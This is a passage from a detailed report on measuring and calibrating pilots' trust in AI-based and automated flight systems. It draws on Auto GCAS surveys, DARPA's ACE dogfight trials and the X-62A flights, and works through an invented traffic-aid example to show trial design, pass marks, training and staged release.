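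The validity objective, EXP-17, is the closest to faithfulness, but EASA proposes no means of compliance for it, whereas it gives several paragraphs to level of detail and timing. An applicant will therefore have to choose a faithfulness test and defend it. The paper also tends to discuss explanations as a way to build trust. It acknowledges that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not raise trust, which would be a success in a calibration study.

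EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of its guidance, open for comment until 12 August 2026, that would extend the framework to reinforcement learning and advanced automation. In a paper for aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) wrote that the level of explanation "should be fit for the safety and operational context", which leaves each project to set its own standard of proof.

### A trial with three versions

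A trial that compares an explanation with no explanation can't separate the effect of the explanation's content from the effect of having any explanation. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They divided 30 people who used a nutrition adviser into groups that received no explanation, a real one, or one that contained no information. The real and empty explanations seemed to produce similar levels of trust.

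Flight testers can use the same three versions but should measure reliance as well as trust. For the invented aid, a trial could run as follows:

1. **Test faithfulness first.** The true explanation is an enlarged picture of the patch of sky that triggered the warning. Testers confirm that removing this patch makes the warning disappear, and that removing nearby patches usually doesn't.
2. **Build the uninformative version.** It is a drawn silhouette with the words "matches traffic", in the same place and at the same size. It only restates the warning, and it is identical for true and false warnings. It must not point to false evidence, or the trial will measure the effect of misleading pilots.
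3. **Give every pilot all three versions.** Twenty-four squadron pilots fly three simulator sessions in haze, one per version. There are six possible orders, and four pilots fly each.
4. **Keep everything else the same.** Each session has ten warnings, four of them false, with normal workload and realistic time limits. Testers rotate the sets of encounters between versions and show a confidence figure in all three sessions or in none.
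5. **Record actions, timing and beliefs.** Testers log whether pilots follow each warning, how long they look at the explanation, and how many of the next 20 warnings they expect to be true.

The trial covers only warnings, because the aid has no triggering patch to show for traffic it has missed. These are invented results, with the same penalties as before:

| Version | False warnings followed | True warnings rejected | Total penalty |
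|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72 of 96 (75%) | 24 of 144 (17%) | 672 |
| Uninformative | 82 of 96 (85%) | 14 of 144 (10%) | 752 |
| True | 58 of 96 (60%) | 22 of 144 (15%) | 544 |

The uninformative explanation made pilots more likely to follow warnings, whether true or false. The true explanation reduced the share of false warnings they followed by 25 percentage points compared with the uninformative one, so its content helped. The 95% interval for this reduction is about 10 points either side, assuming that responses by the same pilot have a correlation of 0.3 and that this comes from stable differences between pilots. Compared with no explanation, the reduction was only 15 points, because the benefit of the content was partly offset by the extra acceptance that comes with any explanation.

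Pilots who meet four false warnings in ten will be unusually alert, so the 60% is not an estimate of over-reliance in service. The trial only compares versions of the display. Comparing pilots' responses to a first failure would require a separate group for each version. Detecting a fall in over-reliance from 75% to 50% with 80% power would take about 58 pilots per group, or 174 across three groups, and few programmes can recruit that many to test one display.

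If the true explanation does no better than the silhouette, the programme should remove the explanation from the cockpit. Engineers may still find it useful for working out why the aid misidentifies clouds as aircraft.

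## What flight programmes have found about pilots' trust

The best evidence about pilots' trust in a flight system comes from the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which contains no machine learning. Researchers surveyed and interviewed F-16 pilots about the system for three years. Programmes in which AI has flown an aircraft have published much about what the aircraft did, but very little about whether pilots' trust matched the AI's reliability.

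| Programme | What researchers measured | Reliability figure for comparison | Evidence on calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Pilots' trust over three years | An estimate from past crashes, and a count of saves | Trust rose as pilots gained experience, but nobody compared it with reliability by condition |
| Air Combat Evolution, trust flights | Gaze, workload, takeovers and questionnaires | None published with the trust results | None yet |
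| X-62A | The aircraft's performance and safety | Officials withheld the win rate | None |
| Ribbit's optionally piloted aircraft | Trust ratings that five people made afterwards | No failure rates | Suggestive, from a weak design |
| Uncrewed wingmen | Trust and workload in simulators | Set by the experimenters | Some, but only in simulators |
| NASA and Wisk | Response times, delays, awareness and workload | None reported | None |

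### How Auto GCAS avoids annoying pilots

Pilots who lose consciousness or become disoriented can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the F-16 received six manual warning systems before Auto GCAS, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and the warnings often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

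The designers of Auto GCAS therefore had to find out how late an automatic recovery must begin for pilots to accept it. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the flight tests. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The designers expressed this limit as time before impact, whereas earlier systems had used height above the ground.

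The nuisance budget is the time between the earliest moment at which pilots would accept an automatic recovery and the last moment at which the hardest possible pull-up would clear the ground. If pilots in a given dive would accept a recovery that began 1.5 seconds before that last moment, the system has 1.5 seconds in which to act before it is too late to avoid the ground. Acting any earlier would annoy the pilot. Lyons and colleagues found that a single equation approximated the timing pilots would accept. The timing was the same for all aircraft because the last possible moment already reflects how hard each aircraft can pull up.

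Two other features help pilots predict what Auto GCAS will do. It recovers the aircraft with a manoeuvre pilots learn in training, a 5 g pull-up with the wings level. As the aircraft approaches the point of recovery, two chevrons on the head-up display move towards each other, so pilots can see that the system is about to act.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about Auto GCAS. The pilots said their trust depended mainly on the absence of false alarms, and that the system's performance in tests, the chevrons and the familiar manoeuvre also helped. All 15 had extensive experience with the system, unlike the squadron pilots who would receive it.

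### Three years of squadron pilots' views

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) studied squadron pilots from 2015 to 2018. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises the results for the F-16:

| Year | Survey responses | Interviews | Pilots who had experienced an activation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | About 10% | Highly variable, moderate at best |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | About 20% | Moderate to high |
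| 3 | 77 | 103 | About 34% | Very high and universal |

In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS and had heard both good and bad stories about it, and there were many early errors. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, still concluded from that year's interviews that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. They noted that pilots had a healthy scepticism and attributed faults to hardware. Their conclusion is a reasonable reading of the interviews, but it is not based on a comparison of pilots' trust with the system's measured reliability.

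Attributing faults to hardware can reflect good or bad calibration. A pilot who learns that a broken sensor caused a false recovery can reasonably keep trusting the software in other aircraft. But a pilot who blames the hardware for every error will never see a reason to trust the software less. Lyons lists technical information about the early errors as a key influence on trust, probably because it helped pilots decide which parts of the system to doubt.

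A single save by Auto GCAS changed many pilots' minds. In May 2016, the system recovered an F-16 after a foreign student lost consciousness during a training flight. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* reports that the Air Force later released the cockpit video. Lyons calls this save the "tipping point" for trust in the second year.

One save is weak evidence of reliability. A system that works in 98% of emergencies is only about twice as likely to save a given pilot as one that works in 50%. The video was better evidence for pilots who had doubted that Auto GCAS would work at all outside a test programme.

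The published reliability figures are also limited. According to AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system can prevent 98% of F-16 pilot deaths from flying into the ground. Lyons and colleagues describe 98% as a design figure based on historical crashes, so it doesn't measure how often the system has succeeded in service. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves, involving 13 pilots. A count of saves leaves out any emergencies in which the system failed. Even with no failures, 12 saves would show with 95% confidence only that the system fails in fewer than about 22% of emergencies.

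### Whether the rise in trust was justified

Much of the rise in trust was probably justified. Pilots came to understand the system better, more of them had experienced it activating, and word spread of real saves. AFRL also passed its findings to the engineers, who used them to improve the system.

But some causes of trust had little to do with reliability. In the first year, pilots' trust varied with their general expectations of automation, which they would bring to any system. The number of survey responses fell by nearly half over the three years, so a change in who answered may explain part of the rise in trust.

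Practice may also have led pilots to trust parts of the system they had not tested. Pilots can trigger the recovery themselves through the Pilot Activated Recovery System, and in the second year they were instructed to use it in training. Lyons reports that using it made them more familiar with the manoeuvre. But this practice gives no evidence that Auto GCAS will detect the ground in time, because the pilot chooses when the recovery starts.

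Pilots also reported a new kind of nuisance activation in the second year. By the third year, they were still waiting for a fix, but their trust was very high. They could predict these activations, so they may have learned to expect them and trusted the system less only in those situations. An overall trust rating can't show whether they did.

The greatest danger is that pilots will fly closer to the ground because their aircraft has Auto GCAS. Its designers assumed pilots would fly as they had before. Lyons and colleagues warned that pilots might use the chevrons to judge how much risk they could take, and Ho and colleagues found that the chevrons could change how pilots fly on operations. By the third year, squadrons were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing, in which a pilot dives to fire a gun at a target on the ground.

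This use may be harmless or even helpful if the chevrons remind pilots to pull up. It would be over-reliance if pilots now pull up later than they would without the system. Testers could use flight recordings to compare how much time pilots had left before impact when they pulled up from similar strafing runs before and after their squadron received Auto GCAS. This would be more informative than asking pilots whether they had become bolder.

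The study also found possible under-reliance. In the first year, some units flew with the system off, including in formation. Testers can't tell from this how individual pilots would have behaved, because the pilots may have been following unit policy. A record of reliance should therefore include who decided to switch the system off and why.

### Trust in an AI dogfighter

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, made trust an explicit aim of its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. DARPA's *ACE* lists methods to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" human trust. Increasing trust conflicts with calibrating it when pilots already trust an agent too much.

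ACE's best-known early result came from simulated dogfights in 2020. Eight teams entered AI agents, and the winning agent then beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course 5–0. Javorsek attributes the victory to the agent's superior aiming and decision-making. The contest could not show when a pilot would rely on the agent, because the human pilot was its opponent rather than its user.

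Researchers studied reliance by giving pilots a second task while an agent directed the dogfight. Javorsek's slides show a pilot dividing attention between commanding a mission and monitoring a partly automated fight, while an eye tracker in the helmet records where the pilot looks. A pilot who trusts the agent should have more attention to spare for the mission.

The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory flew trust tests in the L-29, a two-seat jet trainer. According to *Automating Flight Control*, the AI generated control inputs and a safety pilot carried them out, while cockpit sensors measured the test pilot's physiological responses. This let researchers study trust in a real aircraft without giving unproven software direct control. But the apparent trust in the AI may have been partly trust in the safety pilot.

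The main published result on trust comes from *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022). Nine evaluation pilots took part in nine live-flight scenarios, managing a mission while they monitored an agent that controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers used three possible indicators of trust, which they validated against questionnaires: whether pilots disengaged the agent, how much they cross-checked it, and how high their mental workload was.

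The experiment shows that researchers can collect such data in a real dogfight, a useful advance on simulator studies. But Highland and colleagues left it to future work to determine whether the trust they measured was appropriate, too high or too low. To find out, they would need to score how well the agent flew in each scenario and check whether pilots monitored it more closely when it flew badly.

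They would also need to allow for the demands of the fight. Thompson (2022), in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, examined how workload depends on factors such as the aircraft's relative positions and the distance between them. A pilot may watch the agent more closely at short range because a collision is more likely, even if the pilot's trust has not changed.

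*Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (Lyons, Highland and colleagues, 2022) reports a smaller study in which six test pilot students rated how appropriately an agent behaved against adversaries of low, medium and high difficulty. The ratings varied with the difficulty, which is a promising sign that the students distinguished between situations. But difficulty is only a rough substitute for the agent's performance, since an agent might fly equally well against a strong opponent and win less often. A human pilot also carried out the agent's directions, so the ratings may partly reflect that pilot's flying.

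### Trying to correct trust during a dogfight

Researchers also tried to calibrate pilots' trust while the agent was flying. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes work by the company SoarTech, which used a definition from Okamura and Yamada. The definition compares three probabilities: the agent's chance of success (P_auto), the pilot's estimate of that chance (P_trust), and the pilot's own chance of success doing the task manually (P_man).

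Over-trust: P_trust > P_man > P_auto

Under-trust: P_trust < P_man < P_auto

Under this definition, a wrong estimate counts as misplaced trust only if it favours the worse performer. In haze, pilots expected the invented traffic aid to be right 76% of the time. It was right 60% of the time, and pilots alone were right 64% of the time, so they over-trusted it. In clear air, pilots expected the aid to be right 92% of the time. It was right 95% of the time, and pilots alone were right 77.5% of the time. They slightly underestimated the aid, but their estimate still favoured it over their own judgement, so this was not under-trust.

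This definition is practical for deciding who should do a task, but it leaves out what pilots believe about their own reliability. A pilot who expects to be right 98% of the time when working alone would still reject the invented aid in clear air, although there is nothing wrong with that pilot's trust in the aid under this definition.

SoarTech built a virtual-reality cockpit with three cues. One showed whether the AI agent was on the offensive, neutral or on the defensive. Another gave its estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, and the third showed the direction and intensity of its next manoeuvre. Pilots found the first cue useful, and some wanted it to appear only when the agent was on the defensive. The manoeuvre cue did not fully work during the evaluation.

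The main difficulty was the win estimate. SoarTech intended to base it on the agent's record in similar situations, but Taylor reports that it was hard to compute and had to be reliable to be useful. Different agents also supplied different data. Because an agent could reassess the fight several times a second, the display had to slow the changes enough for a pilot to follow them. Without a dependable estimate of the agent's chances, there was no sound basis for using the display to raise or lower a pilot's trust.

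Smith and Schnell found a clearer benefit in more recent ACE-funded flights with simulated agents, where they also tested a system for directing pilots' attention. Pilots who used it performed their other tasks better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower workload. These are good reasons to develop the system further. But more trust is an improvement only if pilots previously trusted the autonomy too little, and the flights could not show whether they did, because a simulated agent has no real failure rate to compare with pilots' trust.

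### The X-62A dogfights

In September 2023, ACE agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. A safety pilot sat in the X-62A. At a 2024 briefing described in Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, officials said the agents had generally performed well, but withheld the win rate for national security reasons. Colonel James Valpiani, who led the Air Force Test Pilot School, said there was no path to flight certification for an aircraft under machine-learning control.

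Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, ACE's programme manager, said that asking who won did not capture the nuance of the tests. This is a fair point about safety, since an agent can lose a dogfight without doing anything dangerous. But a pilot deciding whether to let an agent fight needs to know how often it wins and against what kind of opponent. Without that information, outsiders can't judge how much trust in its fighting ability is warranted.

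The published safety results are favourable. In a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense, the programme reported that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. According to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*, the safety pilots never had to take over in 21 test flights.

If the flights were independent, 21 flights without a takeover would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 13% of such flights need one. The calculation also assumes that the system stayed the same, but engineers sometimes changed the flight control software within a day, so the flights provide even less evidence about any one version.

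The absence of takeovers also does not show that the safety pilots trusted the agents. They may have trusted the automatic safety limits instead. Testers could find out by asking the safety pilots before each manoeuvre what they expect the agent to do and at what point they would take over.

In May 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A while AI controlled it. The flight showed that a senior official would accept the risk with a safety pilot and other protections in place. It is very weak evidence about pilots' trust, because Kendall was one passenger with an obvious reason to show confidence in the programme. Demonstrations can still affect trust, as the video of the student's rescue did for Auto GCAS, so testers should record which ones their participants have seen.

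In November 2017, pilots used the same aircraft to test Death Claw, a system that automated the final stage of aiming a gun. Javorsek reports that performance improved substantially and that all the pilots' comments were positive. The comments are good evidence that pilots liked an aid that helped them, but they don't show whether the pilots would have noticed if it had aimed at the wrong place.

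### The 2026 intercept tests

In April 2026, an AI agent completed 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet trainer in eight X-62A flights. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agent responded to live data from an infrared sensor, whereas earlier autonomy tests had relied more on simulated target information. A separate programme tested safety rules intended to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that operators set.

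These flights are more relevant to trust because they used a real sensor. An agent with perfect target information can fail only by choosing a bad manoeuvre, but one that uses a sensor can also lose the target or misjudge its position. A pilot may therefore need to trust the agent's manoeuvres more than its tracking, or the reverse.

Ryan gives the number of completed intercepts but not the number attempted, so the success rate cannot be calculated from the article. The article also does not report any measure of trust. To study calibration in such flights, testers could ask the safety pilot before each intercept how likely the agent is to complete it, then compare the answers with the results at different distances and in different weather.

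### Ribbit's optionally piloted aircraft

Wang and colleagues, most of whom work for Ribbit, studied a two-seat aeroplane that the Canadian company had automated. When the three engineers and two pilots reviewed recordings of the 2021–2023 tests, they rated their trust in the system from 0 (none) to 1 (absolute). They also rated the *trust threshold*, the level of trust they needed to leave the system in control.

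| Phase | Trust threshold | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Very low | The pilot sometimes took over because the system drove too gently |
| Take-off | Rising | The pilot's hand hovered over the disengage switch, and a sudden nose-down movement caused distrust even if it was safe |
| Cruise | Lower and fairly steady | Trust grew slowly as the system held its path more precisely than the pilot |
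| Landing | Highest | The pilot's hand again hovered over the switch |

The threshold helps to explain the pilots' behaviour even if their trust did not keep changing. It resembles the threshold for relying on the invented aid, which depends on how bad each kind of error is. If wrongly leaving the system in control during cruise is nine times as bad as wrongly taking over, the pilot should require a 90% chance that the system will succeed. If it is 99 times as bad on landing, the pilot should require a 99% chance. A pilot who estimates the chance at 95% in both phases should let the system fly in cruise but be ready to take over on landing.

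Keeping a hand over the switch near the ground is an easy precaution that lets a pilot take over faster, so it does not prove distrust. Disengagements need similar care in interpretation, because in the taxi results the pilots sometimes took control out of impatience with a system that was working as its engineers intended.

The clearest case of possible under-reliance came in the stability tests, where pilots tolerated less shaking when the automation was flying, even though its control was finer. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the pilots' sense of control and the physical stress of roller-coaster-like motions.

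The pilots' preference may have been partly rational. A pilot who is already moving the controls can stop at once, but one who is monitoring the automation has to notice a problem, disengage the automation and then recover. Better precision in normal operation does not remove that delay. To judge whether the pilots were too cautious, testers would need to know how often the automation went wrong during these manoeuvres and how much longer recovery took when it was in control.

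The ratings are weak evidence. Participants based them partly on the number and timing of disengagements and on the crew's body language. If a pilot sees a hand over the switch in a recording and rates trust as low, the rating isn't independent evidence that low trust put the hand there. Participants also knew how each flight had ended, which may have changed their memory of how much they had trusted the system beforehand.

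Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the flights were not designed to study trust and that their models can't yet make detailed numerical predictions. There were also only five participants, all of whom had helped to develop or test the system. The study is still useful for designing a better one, because it suggests that testers should analyse take-off, cruise and landing separately, ask about trust before the outcome is known, and record the reason for every disengagement.

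### Uncrewed wingmen

Most of the published evidence on trust in uncrewed wingmen comes from simulators, while flight tests have mainly shown that the aircraft can work together. Operator Performance Laboratory (2024) describes a test with Lockheed Martin in which a person aboard an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29s. The L-29s worked together and used simulated weapons to defeat two mock enemy jets. The account gives no results on whether the person's trust matched the L-29s' reliability.

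PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports on a simulator study in which fighter pilots worked with four simulated wingmen. It says that an unreliable wingman increased the pilots' workload but did not reduce their trust in the reliable ones. In calibration terms, keeping trust in the reliable aircraft is a sign of high functional specificity.

This result differs from that of the drone study de Visser and colleagues describe, in which one faulty drone reduced people's trust in three perfect ones. Fighter pilots may be better at judging aircraft individually because they are used to working with wingmen of different abilities, but differences in the tasks and displays could also explain the contrast. Lyons, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the result needs replication.

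Scielzo and Lin's F-16 simulator study came closer to testing calibration, because the experimenters controlled whether the wingmen's combined sensor data was accurate. But two features of the design limit how far its results apply to operational flying. Each mission lasted at most 15 minutes, probably too short for complacency to develop. And after participants destroyed a target or dismissed it as a decoy, the display showed them whether they had been right.

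Pilots in combat may wait hours for that information or never receive it. If a wingman reports destroying a radar but has hit a decoy, the pilot's trust could rise after a failure. A more realistic trial would delay the feedback, or withhold it for some targets, and test whether pilots' estimates of the wingmen's reliability became less accurate.

### One supervisor for three aircraft

NASA and Wisk, a company developing autonomous passenger aircraft, have simulated a civil version of the same problem. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reports that one ground supervisor oversaw three simulated aircraft on fixed routes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The supervisor talked to air traffic controllers, who used existing procedures to handle the flights alongside conventional traffic. The scenarios included routine operations and contingencies.

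The researchers measured response times to messages, task delays, and supervisors' situation awareness and workload. These are sensible measures for deciding whether one person can manage three aircraft. Ryan's account does not list trust among them or report whether supervisors relied too much on the automation.

Good scores on these measures could hide over-reliance. A supervisor might answer every radio call promptly and report a comfortable workload because they have stopped checking two of the three aircraft. Awareness tests could reveal this neglect, but only if the questions cover the aircraft the supervisor is not currently dealing with.

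A follow-up study could introduce a failure in one aircraft while a controller is asking about another. The aircraft might miss a turn while its status display still shows normal operation. Testers would record when the supervisor last checked that aircraft, how long the error went unnoticed, and how reliable the supervisor had expected each of the three aircraft to be. They could then repeat the trial with one aircraft per supervisor to measure how much of the delay came from dividing attention among three.

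## Turning the results into limits, training and approval

When pilots' reliance doesn't match a system's reliability, a test organisation can recommend fixing the system, changing the display, training the crew, restricting the conditions of use or withholding approval. Its recommendation is easier to defend if the programme decided before the trial how much misplaced reliance it would accept.

### Setting a pass mark

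A sensible minimum requirement for the invented traffic aid is that pilots do at least as well with it as without it in every condition. In the earlier results, the aid raised pilots' share of right decisions from 77.5% to 82% in clear air but lowered it from 64% to 60% in haze, so the aid fails this requirement in haze.

The programme also needs a limit on how often pilots act on the aid's errors. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong and a is the share of wrong outputs that pilots act on, pilots act on an error in e × a of all encounters. Suppose the service sets the limit at 5% of encounters, based on how much time pilots usually have to correct a mistake. In clear air, e is 5%, so the aid passes even if pilots act on every error. In haze, e is 40%, so pilots may act on at most 12.5% of the errors (5/40), but they acted on 75%.

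By the same formula, a technical fix would have to raise the aid's reliability in haze from 60% to about 93% if pilots kept acting on 75% of its errors. An update that reached 80% would be a large engineering improvement but would still not be enough.

A separate limit on rejecting right outputs stops pilots from passing by ignoring the aid altogether.

Whether an aid passes depends on the size of the trial as well as the limit. To show with 95% confidence that pilots act on fewer than 12.5% of haze errors, testers could give 23 pilots one error each and require that none act on it, or test 49 pilots and allow up to two to do so. If pilots actually act on 2% of these errors, the aid has a 63% chance of passing the smaller trial and a 93% chance of passing the larger one.

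The National Academies committee describes a traditional Air Force process in which the programme office writes the master plan that contains the thresholds. That office knows the system well but suffers most from a delay. It is better if the service's operators say how much harm is tolerable and the test team says what the trial can measure. An independent reviewer then approves the numbers, and the official who will accept the risk signs them before anyone sees the results.

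*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security, recommends that programme offices keep revising metrics with testers and operators, because technical scores may not reflect performance on a mission. This is good advice until the operational trial begins, after which the programme should not change the pass mark.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

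*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, groups the influences on automation bias into users, technical design and organisations. Training pilots mainly addresses the first group, so testers should find out why pilots made mistakes before recommending training.

| What the trial found | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| Pilots have the wrong idea of the system's reliability | Training that gives the record for each condition |
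| Pilots know the overall reliability but can't tell good outputs from bad ones | A display that helps them check, such as an enlarged picture of the object |
| Pilots know what to do but are too busy to do it | Less workload, or automation of the step they skip |
| The system is poor in a condition that software can recognise | Restricting its use, or disabling it automatically |
| Errors are common, and neither pilots nor software can recognise them | Fixing the system |
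| Errors could destroy the aircraft, and nobody can limit their effects | Withholding approval |

The results for the invented aid in haze match several rows of the table. Pilots overestimated its reliability and could barely tell its errors from its correct outputs, so telling them how often it has been right in haze would solve only part of the problem.

If pilots often switch a system off, testers should check whether they had good reason before training them to tolerate it. At the launch of his CNAS report, Josh Wallin said that in DARPA's dogfighting programme, many of the novel behaviours that had excited developers in simulation led test pilots to shut the autonomy off in the real aircraft (*Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). This seems to conflict with the programme's report that safety pilots never had to take over in 21 flights,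 unless Wallin meant other flights or precautionary shutdowns. The right remedy depends on whether the manoeuvres were dangerous or only unfamiliar.

### Disabling the aid in haze or training pilots to ignore it

People seem to cope better with an aid that disappears than with one that gives wrong answers. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, participants in a process-control simulation got used to a perfect aid, which then either disappeared or made an error. Both changes hurt performance, but the error reduced accuracy much more.

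This favours disabling the traffic aid in haze, provided the display clearly shows that it is off. Otherwise, pilots may take its silence to mean that there is no traffic.

Automatic disabling works only if the aid recognises haze. Suppose the limit is still 12.5%, the aid's detector recognises 80% of haze encounters, and untrained pilots accept everything the aid shows in the other 20%. Suppose also that training pilots to ignore the aid in haze reduces the share of errors they act on to 10% when they are rested, but only to 40% at the end of a long duty day.

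| Remedy | Haze errors acted on, rested pilots | Haze errors acted on, tired pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 10% | 40% |
| Automatic disabling alone | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 2% | 8% |

Only the combination meets the limit for tired pilots. The 2% and 8% are probably optimistic, because pilots who get used to the automatic cut-off may stop watching for haze themselves.

The assumption that training works less well on tired pilots needs testing, because research does not show that fatigue simply makes people rely more on automation. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, reports an experiment in which 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours. The task was made undemanding to induce fatigue, and the automated aid was right either 86.7% or 60% of the time. On the harder of two image tasks, accuracy fell over time, especially with the less reliable aid. The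 students also followed the aid's advice less often as time passed.

In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021) studied 22 Army drone operators who used an aid that was either 90% or 70% accurate. The most tired operators trusted the 90% aid more than the other operators did, and the 70% aid less. Dividing the operators by aid and by three levels of fatigue left fewer than four per group on average, so this result only justifies further research.

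A trained pilot has to notice the haze, remember the rule and apply it every time, whereas an automatic cut-off disables the system when it detects haze, without relying on the pilot. That is a reason to use the cut-off even if tiredness doesn't make pilots too trusting.

A repeat trial of the combined remedy should use pilots who did not take part in the first one and should show that:

- **Tired pilots meet the limit.** Some simulator sessions should come at the end of a normal duty day.
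- **Pilots cope when the detector fails.** Some haze encounters should leave the aid on.
- **Pilots notice the cut-off.** They should start searching for traffic themselves soon after the aid turns off.
- **Reliance in clear air hasn't fallen.** Warnings about haze could make pilots distrust the aid everywhere.

Even if the trial succeeds, haze will remain dangerous, because pilots without the aid judged only 64% of haze encounters correctly. The service may also need to restrict flying in haze, for instance by requiring a controller to watch for traffic.

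### Training pilots with real failures

Telling people that a system can fail has much less effect than letting them see it fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to manage a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that detected and diagnosed faults. They warned all the students that the aid might fail. For half of them, it failed to report two of the ten faults during training.

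In the test that followed, the aid worked for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Among the 23 students whose results counted, 80% of those who had only received the warning overlooked this fault, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced failures. When the aid missed another fault later, the gap nearly closed, to 22.2% and 18.2%, because the first group had now seen a failure too. The early advantage is valuable with a traffic aid because the first aircraft it misses could collide with the pilot's.

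But the training did not protect students when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test. Overall, 74% of students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which wrong diagnoses during training made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them monitor more closely when the aid was silent.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested how 88 students responded to wrong diagnoses in a similar simulation. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all 88 received one at the end. Of those who had seen the earlier error, 4.5% followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others.

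Pilots should practise with both false warnings and missed traffic. If the failures in training all occur in haze, pilots may conclude that the aid never fails in clear air.

The evidence on how long the effect lasts covers only hours. In Reichenbach and colleagues' longer sessions, students who had seen the aid fail early checked 97.4% of the necessary information over the next two hours, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust ratings recovered slowly as the aid kept working but never reached the other group's level. A squadron could include a surprise failure in each pilot's regular simulator training, which would refresh the lesson and show whether it had worn off.

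Training pilots to check more is not enough if they don't take in what they see. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, 18 of the 42 people with an aid followed its diagnosis the first time it was wrong, although 11 of the 18 had looked at all the information that contradicted it. Those who caught the error spent longer on each piece of information once it conflicted with the aid, while those who missed it checked at their usual pace. Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

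A pilot might similarly glance at an empty sky and still turn in response to a false warning. Having pilots say aloud what they see before they act, if there is time, might help and is worth testing.

These results qualify the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. Exposure to failures greatly reduced some of the errors but did not eliminate the bias. All three experiments used students, so a programme should measure the effect on its own pilots.

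### Releasing authority in steps

A programme can release a system for limited use and give it more authority as evidence accumulates. Javorsek presents car makers' gradual introduction of features as a way to verify performance while building trust. The National Academies committee supports "field to learn", in which users receive a rigorously tested system and their feedback guides improvements. But it recommends leaning towards caution until the Air Force has more experience with AI.

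However, trust can grow faster than the relevant evidence. The committee expects a system's good performance on low-risk tasks to give users more confidence in it on high-risk ones. This confidence is justified only if the two kinds of task test the same abilities. Patriot's success against missiles, for example, was poor evidence that it could recognise friendly aircraft.

A pilot's experience with the invented aid could mislead in the same way. If the pilot sees the aid give the right output in 95 of 100 encounters in clear air and three of five in haze, its overall record is 98 out of 105, or 93%. A pilot who uses that figure in haze will overlook the aid's poorer record there.

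Each step therefore needs evidence from the conditions and tasks it adds:

1. **Show traffic in clear air only.** Pilots must meet the pass mark there.
2. **Show traffic in haze.** The aid and its pilots must pass in haze, however long their record in clear air.
3. **Recommend turns.** Testers must check the turns as well as the detections, and measure how pilots recover from a bad recommendation.

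A system's authority also has to shrink when conditions change. The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), an opinion article, proposes specifying which decisions a system may make alone, which need a person's confirmation, and which it may make in an emergency, subject to later review. It also raises the question of whether permission remains valid when the weather, data quality or software changes. For example, the traffic aid might lose permission to recommend turns when its camera is dirty, even in clear air.

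### When an update makes pilots' trust out of date

Pilots learn about the version they fly, and an update can change where it fails. Suppose testers run 300 recorded encounters through the invented aid before and after an update:

| Condition | Right before update | Right after update |
|---|---|---|
| Haze | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Clear air over land | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Clear air over sea | 95 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
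| All encounters | 250 of 300 | 260 of 300 |

The update makes the aid right more often on average, but an experienced pilot will now trust it too little in haze and too much over the sea. A pilot who has five encounters over the sea each month would take four months to see 20 of them, and the aid would be wrong in about five. Although the net gain was only ten right outputs, the aid went from wrong to right or from right to wrong in at least 50 encounters. Testers should report how many encounters changed in this way, because that number shows how much of the pilots' experience is out of date.

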